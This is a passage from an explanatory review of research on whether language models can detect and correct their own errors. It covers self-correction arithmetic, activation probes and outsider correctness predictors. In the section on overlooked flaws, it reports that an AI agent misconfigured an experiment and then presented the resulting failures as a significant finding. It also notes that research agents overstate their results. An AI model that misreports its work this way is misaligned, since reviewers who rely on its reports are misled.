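where h_own and h_user are the activations at the last token of the error. Subtracting a multiple of d while a model processed its own error made it correct more of them, and subtracting a random vector of the same size mostly didn't. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along d, so it must work by some other route.

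### Correcting reasoning without feedback

These results help explain an older, more pessimistic finding. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which showed that models couldn't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and that trying could make the answers worse. A later review by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful case of self-correction that relied on a prompted model's own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

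Revision can do harm even when a model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If the original accuracy is a, and the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones, the new accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c − ad

If 80% of a model's answers are right and revision corrects 20% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones, accuracy falls to 76%. There are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so revision helps only if the correction rate is more than four times the spoiling rate. Outside feedback, such as test results, keeps the spoiling rate low by showing the model which answers to leave alone. Every solution in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so the gain from adding "Wait" measures only the correction rate, not how many correct answers the same word would spoil.

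Tsui found that reasoning models, which revise as they work, had a small or even negative blind spot. A version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 recovered slightly more often from errors in its own turn than from errors in the user's on two of the three test sets. Tsui credits both the examples of correction in the models' training and reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers regardless of the path the reasoning took. Such models may still miss natural errors, because a model must identify a step as possibly wrong before revising it.

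*Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where it reads the text as outside input. The 2023 experiment on snowballing errors supports this idea, because GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session. However, it had made those claims to justify an answer it gave before doing any reasoning. If a model makes a false claim because it learned something false, it will probably accept the claim in a new session too.

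### Overlooking flaws in its own work

Models have left flaws in their own output in tests on realistic work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 drew a crowded chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. This doesn't show that the model favors its own work, because a model that likes crowded charts would choose this one whoever drew it. To detect favoritism, researchers would need to ask the model to rate both charts, then compare its ratings with those of other models or swap the charts' labels.

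In another of those tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who saw only the report might have accepted the finding, because the mistake was in the experiment's setup.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that tried to invent a new training technique. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the gains of a recent human-designed method. According to the subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", so agents seem to overrate their own research, although the reason may be that they judge research poorly in general.

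### Can another model predict its errors as well?

If a model has private knowledge of its own reliability, it should predict its errors better than an outsider with the same information. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They trained each model on records of which MMLU questions Llama had answered correctly, and separately on Qwen's records, then compared the predictions on new questions. Responses in the study averaged 198 tokens, so the answers were more than a single multiple-choice letter.

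When the predictors could read the responses, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both Qwen's answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. (The tests on proofs show that a better solver isn't always a better judge.)

To remove this advantage, the researchers hid the responses and had the models predict from the question alone. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These results are weaker evidence than they look because Llama was right on about 78% of the questions. A program that always predicted "correct" would have done as well as either model.

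Other results from the paper use AUROC, which doesn't have this problem. Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 8B on the records of eight models, then tested it on two others. In predicting whether Phi-3-mini's answers were correct, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's own P(True). For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 0.877 and 0.861. These results show that a small outsider trained on a good record of past answers can match or beat a model's untrained estimate of its own correctness. They don't rule out private knowledge, because the outsider had training that the models judging themselves lacked.

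In tests, an outsider's predictions of whether a model was correct improved when the outsider could see the model's chosen answer, and improved again when it could see how the model had worded its response. Training on records from several models also helped on Spider, a set of tasks in which models turn questions into database queries. For queries by Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.891 after training on several models' records and 0.838 after training on that model's alone.

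### Questions on which the models differ

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model's judgment of its own answers with an outsider's can hide what the model knows about its own correctness that the outsider doesn't. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outsider that can tell whether it knows an answer will therefore usually be right about whether the other model knows it.

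One study trained probes on activations from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, taken after the question but before any answer. Each probe predicted whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. Over all questions, probes that used the model's own activations were not reliably more accurate than probes that used another model's.

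Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but not for mathematics. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which is consistent with it reflecting whether the model has retrieved a fact. Models differ in which minor facts they remember, partly because of their training, while a hard equation tends to be hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that P(IK) was slightly higher on questions that only the model itself could answer.

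But the advantage is small. The paper's figure of about 5% is a share of the distance between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a larger outsider, the differences in AUROC for the three original models were 0.015 to 0.034. The reported percentages imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions.

Testing only on questions where the two models differ also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Over all questions, activations indicating that Gemma knows the answer are a sign that Llama knows it too, so the probe learns to predict that Llama will succeed. But where the models differ, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, and the same signal misleads the probe. This could happen only if Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma in particular, so the result is still evidence of private knowledge, but its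 size doesn't show how much that knowledge would help a user. The comparison over all questions suggests that it would help very little.

Studies of whether models can predict their own behavior, as opposed to their correctness, disagree.

- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their past behavior and predicted how they would act. The correlation with what they did was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4 given the same record.
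- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones.

The last result may not require a model to observe its own internal state. When a model explains an answer, it probably works through the question much as it did the first time, so the explanation would reflect how it usually reasons.

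### Why a model's own errors are hard for it to see

Training that makes models sound sure explains much of their overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used the probabilities of the answer letters as confidence and found that instruction tuning raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. But this training also inflates confidence in answers that the user appears to have written, so it can't fully explain the gap between the two labels.

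A model would struggle to find its own errors even if it had no bias toward its own work. Suppose it considers 100 true claims and 100 false ones, judges 90% of each correctly, and writes down the ones it judges true. Its text will contain 90 true claims and 10 false ones. Although it can reject 90% of false claims in general, it will catch none of these 10 if it rereads the text with the same judgment, because it has already judged them true.

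Suppose a model writes 100 claims and ten are false. A second model that is also right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would catch nine of the ten errors but also reject nine true claims. If it shared the first model's false belief in half of the ten cases, it would catch at most five. Real models are trained on similar data and often fail on the same questions, so a second model probably catches far fewer errors than one with unrelated mistakes would. A stronger model may still catch more because it knows more.

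Changing the label or adding "Wait" can help when a model has the knowledge to spot an error but doesn't use it. The low detection rate for natural errors in Tsui's experiment suggests that for many mistakes the model lacks that knowledge. In those cases, the check has to use something the model didn't have when it wrote the text, such as a source, a test result or a reviewer with different knowledge.
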